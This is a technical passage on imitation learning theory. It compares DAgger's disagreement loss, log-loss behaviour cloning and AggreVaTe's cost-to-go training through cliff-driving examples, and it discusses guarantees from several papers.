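The bound doesn't need u in one case, when the surrogate loss is at least as large as the task cost in every state. A low surrogate loss then means a low cost, and Ross and colleagues obtain J(π̂) ≤ TεN + O(1). But a designer can check this condition only by knowing something about the cost, and DAgger was meant to work without that information. AggreVaTe, the extension that Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2014, uses such information by training on the expert's cost-to-go, so its guarantee keeps the lemma's extra costs, which DAgger's guarantee replaces with u.

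## Why counting disagreements can favour the worse policy

Ross and Bagnell developed AggreVaTe partly because they thought DAgger could learn to drive off a cliff. In their example, a learner practises on a road near the edge of a cliff, and an expert driver labels the states it reaches. On the road, the learner can't copy the expert perfectly. If it drives straight over the edge, however, the expert's label from then on is always "go straight", which is easy to copy. A policy that goes over the edge can disagree with the expert less often than one that stays on the road, so a method that only counts disagreements may favour the policy that goes over the edge.

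### What the cliff argument assumes

The argument assumes that all disagreements count equally, which is true of the disagreement loss by definition. *Dual Policy Iteration* (Sun, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) writes this out for a finite set of actions. In each state, the extra costs of the available actions form a list, which near the cliff might be 0 for the expert's action, 0.1 for drifting wide and 99 for going over the edge. DAgger's training loss replaces this list with 0, 1 and 1. The costs appear in the paper's bound only as a single maximum, as in DAgger's bound, uTε.

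Some errors must also be unavoidable. If Π contains a policy that matches the expert everywhere on the road, that policy has a disagreement of 0, and no policy that leaves the road can beat it. Ross and Bagnell worry that a method based on agreement alone "may poorly trade-off inevitable mistakes". The mistakes don't have to be frequent, because going over the edge takes a single disagreement. A policy that stays on the road does better only if it disagrees less than once per run, which means an error rate below 1 per cent in a run of 100 decisions and below 0.1 per cent in a run of 1,000.

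Finally, the expert must be easier to imitate after the fall than before it, which requires the run to continue and the expert to keep labelling. If the simulator stopped at the fall, a policy that left the road at its first decision would produce one recorded state and one disagreement, an error rate of 100 per cent. DAgger's success in Super Tux Kart didn't test this condition, because the game put a fallen kart straight back on the track and no stretch of easy states followed.

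### Two policies compared

A small example shows how much disagreement and cost can differ. In it, a run has T = 100 decisions, the expert's total cost is 0, and Π contains only two policies.

Policy A disagrees with the expert in 10 per cent of its decisions, whatever state it is in. On the road each disagreement costs 0.1, and the car is back on the expert's line at the next decision. A never goes over the edge. Its total cost is 100 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 1.

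Policy B drives over the edge from any state on the road. It does this at decision 1, which has an immediate cost of 0, and then agrees with the expert at the remaining 99 decisions, which cost 1 each. Its average disagreement is 1/100 = 0.01 and its total cost is 99.

Policy A makes ten errors per run with an extra cost of 0.1 each, while B makes one with an extra cost of 99. B's total extra cost is therefore 99 times A's, but an engineer who saw only the error rates, 10 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B, would choose B.

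The bound uTε also ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Both are on the road at decision 1, where the worst available action adds 99 to the total cost, so u = 99 for both. The bound for B is 99 × 100 × 0.01 = 99, which is exactly its cost. The bound for A is 99 × 100 × 0.10 = 990, although no policy can cost more than 100. Both bounds hold, but a policy with a lower upper bound doesn't necessarily have a lower cost.

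If u covers only the actions a policy takes, it drops to 0.1 for A and stays at 99 for B. The bounds are then 1 and 99, which are exact and rank the policies correctly. But to compute them, the designer has to know what each policy's errors cost, and DAgger doesn't collect that information.

The result can still hold if B copies the expert imperfectly after the fall. If B disagrees in a fraction b of the last 99 decisions, its average disagreement is (1 + 99b)/100, which is below A's 0.10 as long as b is less than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The expert need only be slightly easier to imitate below the cliff than on the road. If B does copy the expert perfectly after the fall, a longer run widens the gap. With T = 1,000, B's disagreement drops to 0.001 and its cost rises to 999, while A's cost is 10.

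### The objective and the algorithm

B has the lower average disagreement when each policy is scored on the states it visits itself. Ross and colleagues say they want to minimise this average. But DAgger's retraining step minimises disagreement on states collected in earlier runs, and these states stay fixed during training and are the same for every candidate policy. The easy states that B would reach therefore lower its measured disagreement only if an earlier run has reached them.

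The outcome then depends on whose runs are in the data.

| Runs in the data | Disagreement of A | Disagreement of B | Policy that retraining selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's runs only | 0.10 | 1 | A |
| Expert's runs and A's | 0.10 | 1 | A |
| B's runs only | 0.10 | 0.01 | B |
| One run by the expert and one by B | 0.10 | 0.505 | A |

DAgger normally starts with the expert's runs, which contain only road states. B disagrees with the expert in every one of them, so retraining selects A. A's runs then add more road states, so retraining keeps selecting A in every later round. With this start, DAgger avoids the cliff even though all the argument's assumptions hold.

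The algorithm also allows training to start from any policy in Π. If it starts from B, the first run produces one road state and 99 states from below the cliff. Retraining on these states selects B, and the next run produces the same mixture, so every later round selects B too. B's disagreement equals the share of road states in the data, while A's is always 0.10. Retraining therefore selects B whenever fewer than one in ten of the recorded states are on the road.

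DAgger's theorem holds for both starts. With each start, the best policy doesn't change between rounds, so the regret is zero. Starting from the expert's runs gives εN = 0.10 and a bound of 990, while starting from B gives εN = 0.01 and a bound of 99. Training from B therefore has the better guarantee, even though it leaves the learner below the cliff.

Letting the expert make some of the decisions can help training recover from a bad initial policy. Suppose the initial policy is B and the expert makes 95 per cent of the decisions in the first round. The car stays on the road until B first makes a decision, so on average about 20 in 100 states are road states. B's disagreement on these data is about 0.20, so retraining switches to A. If the expert makes only 90 per cent of the decisions, the two policies have almost the same disagreement.

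After such a rescue, the sequence of policies contains both B and A, and DAgger has to return one of them. The theorem's rule is to choose the policy with the lowest surrogate loss on its own states. This selects B, whose loss is 0.01 compared with 0.10 for A, even though retraining had already replaced B. A validation test that counts crashes would select A.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, make the same distinction between objective and algorithm for DAeQuIL, a relative of DAgger. In each round, DAeQuIL searches a family of measures supplied by the designer for the one on which learner and expert differ most, then trains the learner to reduce that difference. Like DAgger, it trains on states visited by past policies. Minimising the loss on the current policy's own states would require new runs after every small update, which Swamy and colleagues want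 to avoid.

When Π doesn't contain the expert's policy, the more efficient procedure needs a stricter condition for its guarantee. Some policy in Π must come close to the expert on the states that each policy in Π visits, whereas the direct approach only needs a policy that comes close on the states it visits itself. If closeness is measured by disagreement, B meets the weaker condition with an error of 0.01. A meets the stricter condition with an error of 0.10, but B fails it completely because it disagrees with the expert in every road state.

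Starting from the expert's data doesn't fully remove the danger. A real learner that has seen only a few hundred images may fall in its early rounds, and every fall adds states from below the cliff. Suppose one expert run is followed by 19 runs of poor policies that go over the edge at their fifth decision. Each of the 19 adds 5 road states and 95 others, so only 195 of the 2,000 recorded states are on the road, and B overtakes A. The early Super Mario Bros. runs, with Mario stuck in one place, may have skewed the data in the same way, though less severely.

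A policy whose errors are rare but fatal is a more realistic danger than B, because retraining can select it even from the normal start. Let Π contain A and a policy D, which matches the expert in 999 of every 1,000 road states and drives over the edge in the other one. On the expert's states, D's disagreement is 0.001 and A's is 0.10, so retraining selects D. If the fatal states occur at random, D goes over the edge in nearly one run out of ten, and its expected total cost is about 4.8, compared with 1 for A. D's advantage comes from the road itself, where driving over the edge counts the same as drifting wide, rather than from easy states below the cliff.

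### More data and richer policy classes

More data won't reduce A's errors in the two-policy example, because they come from the limits of Π. A larger Π might reduce them, and if it contains a policy that matches the expert everywhere, minimizing disagreements no longer conflicts with minimizing cost.

Enlarging Π reduces the number of errors but does not control where they occur, unless the larger class includes a policy that matches the expert perfectly. Adding D to a class that contained only A cuts the error rate on the expert's states from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent but raises the cost from 1 to 4.8. D would match A's cost only if its fatal errors fell to about one in 5,000 road states.

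Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that when one mistake can trap the learner for the rest of the run, an error rate of κ in a single state can produce a loss on the order of κT², even if the expert labels every state the learner reaches. To keep the loss proportional to T, the learner has to reduce κ in proportion to 1/T, so a run ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate. A designer can't count on a richer policy class to reduce the error rate that far, particularly when the expert has information the learner lacks, as the planner did in Super Mario Bros.

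### Squared error on continuous actions

Squared error, the usual loss for steering angles, penalises large deviations from the expert's angle more than small ones, but it doesn't account for their consequences. On a wide, empty stretch of road, steering five degrees off the expert's angle gives a squared error of 25 and does no harm. Where the road has no shoulder, steering one degree off, towards the edge, gives a squared error of 1 and may send the car over.

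Squared error can also favour the worse policy when the expert doesn't always act the same way. Swamy and colleagues simulated an operator who teaches a drone to fly through a forest. The operator only wants the drone to get through, and demonstrates many different ways around the trees. Suppose a tree is straight ahead, and half of the demonstrated turns are 20 degrees to the left and half are 20 degrees to the right. Always turning right has an average squared error of 800, since half the labels are 40 degrees away. Flying straight has an average of only 400, so training picks that heading and the drone hits the tree.

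In the experiment, DAgger flew into the first tree it met. Its interactive labels didn't help, because the expert's corrections near a tree also average out to straight ahead. Simply counting disagreements would have worked better in this case, though, because a right turn disagrees with only half of the labels, while flying straight disagrees with all of them.

DAeQuIL got much further into the forest. The operator gave it two measures. One is a signal from the drone's perception system that a crash is imminent, and the other is the size of the change in heading, regardless of direction. The expert turns sharply whenever the signal is on, and the learner can match this by turning sharply in either direction.

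The experiment shows that DAgger can fail because of the choice of loss even when the expert labels the learner's own states, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. Swamy and colleagues used a simulated operator and a single forest layout, averaged the results over ten trials, and chose the two measures to suit the task. When they tested both methods on landing a simulated rocket, DAgger and DAeQuIL did about equally well and soon matched the expert. Behaviour cloning alone could nearly solve that task, which left little room for improvement. The forest also differs from the original cliff argument, because the drone gained nothing from easy states after a crash. It is closer to the case of D, where the training loss doesn't distinguish harmless deviations from fatal ones.

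### The case for leaving costs out

DAgger needs no cost function, so an incorrect one cannot distort what it learns. This is a serious advantage, because people often turn to imitation when they have no usable cost function. Duisterhof and colleagues even define imitation learning by its lack of access to a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Driving on a road beside a cliff fits both cases in which lecture slides from the University of Toronto recommend imitation: control problems where it is hard to write a dense cost function (one that scores individual decisions and not just the final result), and those where free exploration would be slow or dangerous.

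A wrong cost function can be worse than having none. Suppose an engineer computes the cost from the car's distance to the lane markings, using a camera system that returns 0 when it finds no markings. A's measured cost is still 1, but B's is 0 because there are no lane markings below the cliff. Training on the long-term value of this cost would select B even from the expert's data, where counting disagreements selects A.

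Labels also take fewer runs to collect than cost estimates. Ross and Bagnell point out that the expert can label every state in a run, so 100 decisions yield 100 labels, while estimating the long-term cost of a single action may take an entire run. Estimating the cost of driving over the edge this way also requires driving over it, at least in a simulator. As a compromise, they suggest using DAgger to train a reasonable policy, then refining it with a smaller number of cost estimates.

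Even correct costs can be misleading if they are calculated for a driver more skilled than the learner can be. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, the expert takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, and a longer, safe road leads to the same place. The short road has the lower cost for the expert, but no policy in Π can stay on it.

These are good reasons to use DAgger where costs are unknown or hard to measure. But the disagreement loss is also a cost function, which assigns a cost of 1 to every departure from the expert and 0 to everything else. It ranks policies correctly if all departures cost about the same. In the two-policy example, one departure costs 990 times as much as another, and a designer who knows only that falling off a cliff is bad can improve on equal weights.

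Ross and Bagnell suggest that a crude estimate may be enough, which we can check in the example. On their own states, A makes ten errors per run and B makes one, so A ranks higher if the designer weights going over the edge more than ten times as heavily as an ordinary error. The true ratio is 990, so the estimate can be too low by a factor of almost 100 and still rank A above B. Ranking A above D requires a more accurate estimate. D makes so few mistakes that the weight has to exceed about 100, while the true ratio averages only about 500 because a late fall affects fewer remaining decisions. A guess of 50 would correctly reject B but wrongly select D over A.

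Leaving costs out is hardest to justify when the expert is a program that already computes them. ExIt (Expert Iteration) trains a fast policy to imitate a slower tree search, which compares actions by looking several steps ahead. Sun and colleagues note that ExIt uses DAgger for this step, so the fast policy learns which action the search chose but not how much worse the others were. In their analysis, DAgger can guarantee at best a policy as good as the search, even if training eliminates all disagreement. An update that uses the costs can produce a policy that is better than the search.

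## When the learner cannot match the expert

The cliff argument depends on errors that the learner can't avoid. If the learner can match the expert everywhere, then with enough data it will, whether or not training weights errors by cost, because a perfect match has zero loss under any positive weights. The weights can still affect which errors disappear first while data are scarce. They matter much more when every policy in Π makes mistakes, because they then determine which mistakes remain however much data the learner collects.

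### How a mismatch arises

Suppose the country road crosses a series of hills, and the car's camera can't see past the crests. The road bends beside the ditch after one crest in ten and runs straight after the others. The expert knows the road and slows down only before the bends. The learner sees the same image at every crest, so a deterministic policy either always slows down or never does.

Never slowing disagrees with the expert at 10 per cent of the crests, and always slowing disagrees at 90 per cent. Suppose a missed bend adds 50 to the total cost on average, and needless slowing adds 0.1. The average cost per crest is then 0.1 × 50 = 5 for never slowing and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for always slowing. Counting disagreements selects the policy that never slows, and more recordings would not change that. Weighting a missed bend more than nine times as heavily as a needless slowing reverses the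 choice. The weights would not matter if the learner had a map that marked the bends, because it could then match the expert at every crest.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of error from those due to limited demonstrations or imperfect optimisation, since neither more data nor more computation reduces it. The first cause it gives is that the expert and learner perceive different things. A human driver may understand a hand gesture at a junction that the car's software can't interpret, and engineers often train walking robots to copy a simulated expert that uses information available only in the simulator. The expert and learner may also have different bodies. A humanoid robot can't reproduce every human movement, and wear gradually changes a robot's dimensions, so even demonstrations from a machine of the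 same model may not fit exactly. Another cause is a difference in size, when a small network has to copy a larger one.

### Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, mainly studies the opposite case, where Π contains the expert's policy. Plain cloning then does much better than the T²ε bound.

The learner assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action, and its loss on a recorded decision is log(1/π(a|s)), where a is the expert's action. The loss is about 0.1 if the learner gave that action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The losses over a run add up to log(1/p), where p is the probability that the learner would have made all the expert's choices. Minimising this *logarithmic loss* therefore selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

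For a deterministic expert, a finite Π that contains the expert's policy, and n recorded runs, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest total cost a run can have. The horizon T does not appear. If each decision can cost up to 1, R can be as large as T, and the bound is linear in T where the older analysis of cloning gave T². If a whole run can cost at most 1, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon at all.

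The improvement comes from counting runs that contain a disagreement instead of counting every disagreement. Let ρ be the probability that the learner's choice differs from the expert's at least once in a run.

1. A run without any disagreement costs the same as the expert's, and a run with one costs at most R more. The loss of performance is therefore at most Rρ.
2. ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner drives. As in the older cloning proof, the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so if one contains none, neither does the other. What the learner would do after leaving the expert's path no longer matters to the proof.
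3. Training makes ρ small. A policy that disagrees in a fraction ρ of runs matches all n recorded runs with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, so the recordings eliminate nearly all policies for which ρ is much larger than log|Π|/n.

The older analysis bounds the error rate per decision, ε, by about log|Π|/n. It then multiplies by T for the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run, and by R for the damage. The bound on ε and the multiplication by T are each exact in some problem, but not in the same one. The error rate is as high as ρ only if the learner disagrees with the expert at every decision in a bad run, while multiplying by T is exact only if it disagrees once. At the fork in the road, where one wrong turn decides the whole run, ε is ρ/T, so T²ε is only Tρ.

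The disagreement loss has a guarantee of the same order if Π contains only deterministic policies and training reaches zero errors on the recordings. Foster and colleagues argue that the logarithmic loss is more robust when training stops short of the minimum. A shortfall of ε₀ can worsen the learner's performance by RTε₀ with the disagreement loss, but only by about Rε₀ with the logarithmic loss. Much of this difference arises because they average the disagreement shortfall over decisions but total the logarithmic one over a run.

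### When one outcome dominates the cost

Training with the logarithmic loss uses no information about cost. Cost appears only in the guarantee, as the factor R. With a million policies in Π and δ = 0.05, 8 log(2|Π|/δ) is about 140, so the loss of performance is at most about 140R/n.

Suppose first that the worst possible run ends with a scratch, which counts as a loss of 1. After 14,000 recorded runs, the loss is at most 0.01 per run, or one scratch per hundred runs. Now suppose a run can also end in a crash as bad as 10,000 scratches. With the same 14,000 runs, the loss is only guaranteed to be at most 100 scratches per run, equivalent to one crash per hundred runs. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 again would take 140 million runs.

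The recordings limit ρ to at most about 1 per cent here, whatever the runs cost. The proof then counts every run with a disagreement as the worst run possible. DAgger's bound makes the same simplification when it replaces individual extra costs with u, but applying it to whole runs is coarser because it gives no credit for recovery. The loss still goes to zero as n grows, because the learner can match the expert, but the number of runs needed grows with the cost of the worst possible run.

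### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which an expert can recover from any error at a cost of 1, so u = 1. Even on this problem, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of T/n, whether or not it queries the expert during training. In the realizable case, DAgger therefore can't outperform cloning with the logarithmic loss on every problem.

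This seems to contradict the 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues on the fundamental limits of imitation learning. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises their result as showing that T²/n is the best possible rate for cloning when the number of states is finite. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the policy may differ at every decision. A learner with a separate policy for decision 500 gets only one example for it from each run, and log |Π| grows in proportion to T.

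The table compares the rates when each decision can cost up to 1. K is the logarithm of the number of available policies. In the second row, that number is counted for a single decision. The rates omit constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Expert | Policy | Loss with cloning | Loss with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One for all decisions | TK/n | No better in the worst case |
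| Deterministic | A separate one for each decision | T²K/n | uTK/n |
| Randomised | One for all decisions | T√(K/n) | No better in the worst case |

All of these results assume that Π contains the expert's policy, and none of the methods uses the task cost. Interaction helps in the second row if u is well below T, the gain that Rajaraman and colleagues found under recoverability. The first row is more typical of practice, because a neural network usually applies the same weights at every decision. In the third row, reaching a fixed loss takes on the order of T² runs even with interaction, because learning an expert's probabilities accurately takes many observations. If no single action raises or lowers the expected outcome by more than a constant, the number of runs drops to the order of T.

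Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one construction with two decisions, the expert makes its first move at random in an elaborate pattern, but a simple second move can repair any first move. A cloning method that must choose a policy from Π has to learn the pattern, which can take arbitrarily many recordings. DAgger observes the states after its own first moves and quickly learns the repair. In another construction, the expert follows one of two policies, and its action in a state it never visits would reveal which. An interactive learner that deliberately goes to that state identifies the expert almost at once, but DAgger does not look for such states and gains nothing. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, but the examples show that a worst-case comparison over all problems can hide large differences in particular ones.

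### The Walker2d and BeamRider experiments

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* tests experimentally whether the loss stops growing with the horizon. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right by controlling its joints through six continuous actions. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the player chooses among nine actions based on the screen image. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the learners had the same architectures but started from random weights. Foster and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1, which keeps the range of total rewards roughly constant as runs get longer.

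The experiments used horizons of 50 to 500 decisions in Walker2d and 50 to 300 in BeamRider. For a given number of recorded runs, the loss hardly changed as the horizon grew in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Longer runs contain more examples, which may explain the fall. The plotted losses lie roughly between −0.1 and 0.2 of the expert's score in Walker2d and between 0.05 and 0.3 in BeamRider. A negative loss means the learner scored higher than the expert.

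Two other tasks gave less uniform results. A learner that had to close sets of brackets in the right order did worse as the sequences got longer, and one that steered a car around obstacles did slightly worse. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the experts, which need more complex policies for longer tasks. In support, they report that a rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the network weights, rose sharply for the brackets and mildly for the car.

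The experiments isolate the effect of T. They keep the range of total rewards fixed and give the learner the same kind of network as the expert, so they provide little evidence about catastrophic costs or about learners that can't match the expert. One comparison is relevant to the choice of loss, though. When Foster and colleagues trained the walker with squared error, some policies had almost the same error on held-out recordings but earned quite different rewards.

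### Continuous actions

The guarantee for the logarithmic loss requires a learner that can match the expert's actions exactly. Exact agreement is almost impossible when steering angles are continuous, so the learner disagrees at every decision. Then ρ is 1 and the bound Rρ equals R, which is already the most a run can cost. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the guarantees for both the disagreement loss and the logarithmic loss fail in this way for deterministic experts. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same point and analyses an expert with added noise instead. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results in Walker2d, where the actions are continuous and the expert was deterministic.

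Measuring how far the learner's action is from the expert's is a natural alternative, but a small distance on the expert's states does not guarantee a small one when the learner is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues consider smooth, stable systems, in which disturbances die out quickly both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the learner has only recordings and doesn't know the dynamics. If the learned policy is also smooth and deterministic, there are problems in which its error during execution is at least exp(cT) times the best achievable error on the expert's states, for some constant c > 0. The same holds if the policy adds random noise that doesn't depend on the state.

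An error of one millionth that grows exponentially, by 10 per cent at each decision, reaches 1 after about 145 decisions. This does not contradict the T²ε bound, because the rate of disagreement ε is already 1 here.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. A smooth policy that follows the recordings closely enough destabilises at least one system, and small errors then grow. The difficulty comes from the unknown dynamics rather than the unknown cost, since the lower bound holds even for a fixed cost function. The learner is also not misspecified in the usual sense, because the expert's policy is as smooth as the policies the learner may choose.

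More complex policies can avoid the problem. With *action chunking*, the policy commits to several actions without looking at the state in between. A *diffusion policy* produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In a simulation of about thirty steps on one of the hard systems, errors accumulated rapidly under cloning with squared error. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. But random inputs, or no inputs, eventually did better than all the learned policies because the system settled down by itself.

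Better data can also help. Ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around its usual path. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose in the 1980s. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that relies only on recordings can avoid exponential growth in general. These theorems don't cover learners that query the expert during training, so they don't rule out DAgger.

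### Cloning when every policy makes mistakes

The advantages of the logarithmic loss are less certain when Π doesn't contain the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues note that, in this case, cloning with the disagreement loss can still lose on the order of T²ε, where ε is the error rate of the best policy in Π.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that error can again grow with the horizon T, even under the logarithmic loss. It measures the distance between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of their runs, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if no run can come from both policies. In one example, Π contains a policy at a distance of ε² from the expert, but the logarithmic loss selects one at a distance on the order of Tε². With ε² = 0.0001 and T = 1,000,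 the selected policy's distance is about 0.1, ignoring constants.

The logarithmic loss is also infinite for any policy that gives a recorded action a probability of 0, so a single recorded action can eliminate an otherwise good policy, even if the action made no difference to the outcome. If the expert is a network that outputs action probabilities, training can avoid this by mixing some of the expert's probabilities into the learner's.

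A statistical method that compares policies on whole runs limits the increase to a constant factor, but Rohatgi and colleagues consider it computationally impractical. They also prove that methods that fit each decision separately can't in general avoid a factor of T, even with unlimited data. The result covers some interactive methods, including forward training. In the example used for the proof, however, the best policy's distance from the expert is only 2⁻ᵀ, so for T = 100 even a hundredfold increase is negligible. It would take a stronger example to show that the factor of T matters in practice. All of these methods try to match the expert's distribution of runs and use no information about cost.

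### Finding out which mistakes are costly

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that cannot avoid all mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious. They give the example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball from a person who can jump higher. Practising from positions close to the rim helps little if the robot can never reach them, so the robot would do better to learn a layup.

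The method STILE shows that the recordings can contain enough information even when no policy in Π matches the expert. It assumes that Π is finite and the dynamics are known, so the designer can calculate which states and actions each policy would produce. It then picks the policy whose states and actions are closest to the recorded ones. The loss is proportional to the horizon times the smallest such distance in Π, plus a sampling error that falls with the square root of the number of examples. STILE needs no cost function, but it has to compare every pair of policies, which is impossible for neural networks.

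Knowing the costs doesn't remove this computational difficulty in general. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound for problems in which the learner can query the expert's cost-to-go for any action in any state, or try any action in a simulator. Even then, finding a policy within 1/4 of the optimum can take a number of queries proportional to |Π|, which in these problems can be as large as 2ᵀ, or about a billion for T = 30. The expert's cost-to-go may be of little use to a learner that can't continue as the expert would.

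A practical method therefore needs some further assumption about the problem. Their algorithm GUITAR learns a cost function from a set of candidates supplied by the designer and trains a policy against it by practising from chosen starting states. If these are the expert's states and expert data are unlimited, the loss is at most

Tε_Π + T²ε_opt + T√(log M/N),

where M is the number of candidate cost functions and N the number of training rounds. The second and third terms shrink with more practice and more rounds. The first does not. It depends on ε_Π, which measures how much improvement the learner misses because it can only choose policies from Π, in the worst case over the candidate costs. This term is linear in T only if ε_Π stays bounded, and ε_Π can itself be as large as T.

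GUITAR thus needs a set of candidate costs that includes the true one. It also needs suitable starting states. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues report that practising from states the robot could reach worked better than practising from the expert's states.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) instead relaxes the requirement on the learner, which now has to represent only the expert's value function (the cost-to-go with the sign reversed) rather than the expert's policy. This can be much easier. Suppose an expert passes trees on the left or right according to a complicated habit, and both sides are equally safe. To copy the expert, the learner has to learn the habit, but to represent the value function it only has to learn that both sides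 are equally safe.

The OVI algorithm never observes costs. The designer supplies a set of candidate value functions that includes the expert's, and the algorithm trains the policy one decision at a time. At each decision, it collects states that the learner reaches and asks the expert what it would do in them. It then finds the candidate that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the learner's, shifts the learner towards actions with high value under that candidate, and repeats. If the learner does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate, it also does so under the expert's true value function, which is one of them.

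OVI's guarantee requires on the order of T⁵R⁴/ε⁴ expert queries for a loss of ε, ignoring logarithmic terms. Log-loss cloning requires a number of runs proportional to R/ε in the deterministic, realizable case. A single catastrophic outcome that raises R would therefore increase OVI's requirement far more than log-loss cloning's, if the acceptable loss stays the same. A variant of OVI reduces the number of queries to the order of T³R²/ε² but doesn't reduce the number of runs the learner has to make.

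The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In four standard control tasks, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had layers of between 2 and 64 units. Viano and colleagues gave interactive methods ten rounds of expert labels and offline methods ten recorded runs, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI performed best across the range and still did well with only 2 units. Unlike the version in the theorem, this version of OVI used one policy for all decisions, and such a small network may also be unable to represent the value function exactly.

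Viano and colleagues also prove that a learner that can represent the value function but not the policy needs interaction. If it learns from recordings alone, the number of runs it needs can grow in proportion to the number of states, even with only two decisions and two candidate value functions. Knowing the exact immediate cost of every action is also not enough, with or without interaction, even with only two decisions. A learner may know that the ditch costs 1 but not which turn leads there, whereas the expert's cost-to-go includes that information.

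## Training on the expert's cost-to-go

AggreVaTe, short for "aggregate values to imitate", keeps DAgger's loop but changes what the system records. DAgger records the action the expert would have taken, while AggreVaTe tries an action, lets the expert finish the run and records the cost of the rest of the run. Ross and Bagnell proposed the method in 2014 so that training could distinguish harmless disagreements with the expert from fatal ones. By the performance difference lemma, the extra costs of the learner's actions add up to the gap between its total cost and the expert's, so a policy that keeps these extra costs low on the states it visits performs nearly as well as the expert.

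### How AggreVaTe works

Each round consists of many runs, and each run produces one record.

1. The current policy starts to drive. In the first round, the expert usually does this.
2. The system interrupts the driver at a random decision t. All T decisions are equally likely.
3. The system carries out some action a in the current state s. The action may be a poor one, because the aim is to find out what it costs.
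4. The expert takes over at the next decision and drives to the end of the run.
5. The system adds up the task costs from decision t onwards. The sum is an estimate of the expert's cost-to-go Q*(s,a), and the system stores it with s, t and a.
6. After enough runs, the learning algorithm trains a new policy on the records of all rounds so far, and the next round begins. After N rounds, the system returns the policy that does best on validation.

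The record includes t because the same mistake adds more cost when more of the run remains. As in DAgger, the expert may make some of the decisions before t in the early rounds, and any no-regret learner can replace retraining on the whole collection.

In the five-decision run from lane to ditch, the record for failing to steer back at decision 3 would have a cost of 2.1, while a record for steering back would have a cost of 0.1. Once the car is in the ditch at decision 4, turning left and turning right both have a cost of 2, so training doesn't favor either.

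The designer doesn't need a formula for the task cost, but the system must be able to observe the cost of a run, and the expert must be able to take over in any state the learner reaches. If the expert is a planning program, it can sometimes compute the cost-to-go of every action without any driving.

### Cost-sensitive classification

The training in step 6 is a *cost-sensitive classification* problem. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, define an example as an input with a cost for each possible class. The goal is to learn a function that minimises the expected cost of the class it picks. Ordinary classification is the special case in which the right class costs 0 and every other class costs 1. DAgger's disagreement loss amounts to this special case. In AggreVaTe, the classes are the actions and the costs are the expert's costs-to-go.

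Finding the policy in Π with the lowest total cost on the records is often computationally hard. As a simple alternative, Ross and Bagnell describe using least squares to fit a function that predicts the cost-to-go from the state, time and action. The policy then picks the action with the lowest predicted cost.

At the hill crests, the camera can't see whether a bend follows, so regression predicts the average extra cost of each action, which is 5 for driving on and 0.09 for slowing. The policy therefore slows down at every crest.

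Cost-sensitive classification usually assumes a full list of costs for each input, but a run gives the cost of only one action. Regression can still be used, because each record is a separate data point for one state and one action. The designer must still choose which action to try. Choosing uniformly at random is simple but wasteful, so Ross and Bagnell suggest *contextual bandit* algorithms, which use the features of the state to decide which actions are worth trying. They remark that only the final policy matters here, not the cost of the actions tried during training. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real road some of those actions would crash the car.

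Least squares also has a weighting problem. In the ditch with 300 decisions left, every action has a cost-to-go of 300. A prediction error of 5 there counts as much as an error of 5 at the bend, although only the error at the bend can change what the policy does.

### The guarantee

AggreVaTe's theorem uses the same online game as DAgger's, but the loss of a policy in each round is now the average of Q*(s,π(s)) over the states that the current policy visits. Two quantities describe how well training does:

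- ε_class is the smallest average extra cost that any one policy in Π achieves on the pooled states of all rounds, measured against the cheapest action in each state.
- ε_regret is the online learner's average regret.

With unlimited data in each round, Ross and Bagnell prove that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O(Q_max T log T/(αN)).

The last term accounts for any help the expert gives before decision t. Q_max is the expert's largest cost-to-go, and α sets how fast the expert's share of the decisions before t shrinks from round to round. This term and ε_regret both vanish as N grows, which leaves a loss of at most Tε_class. The recoverability constant u doesn't appear, because AggreVaTe's training loss is already a cost.

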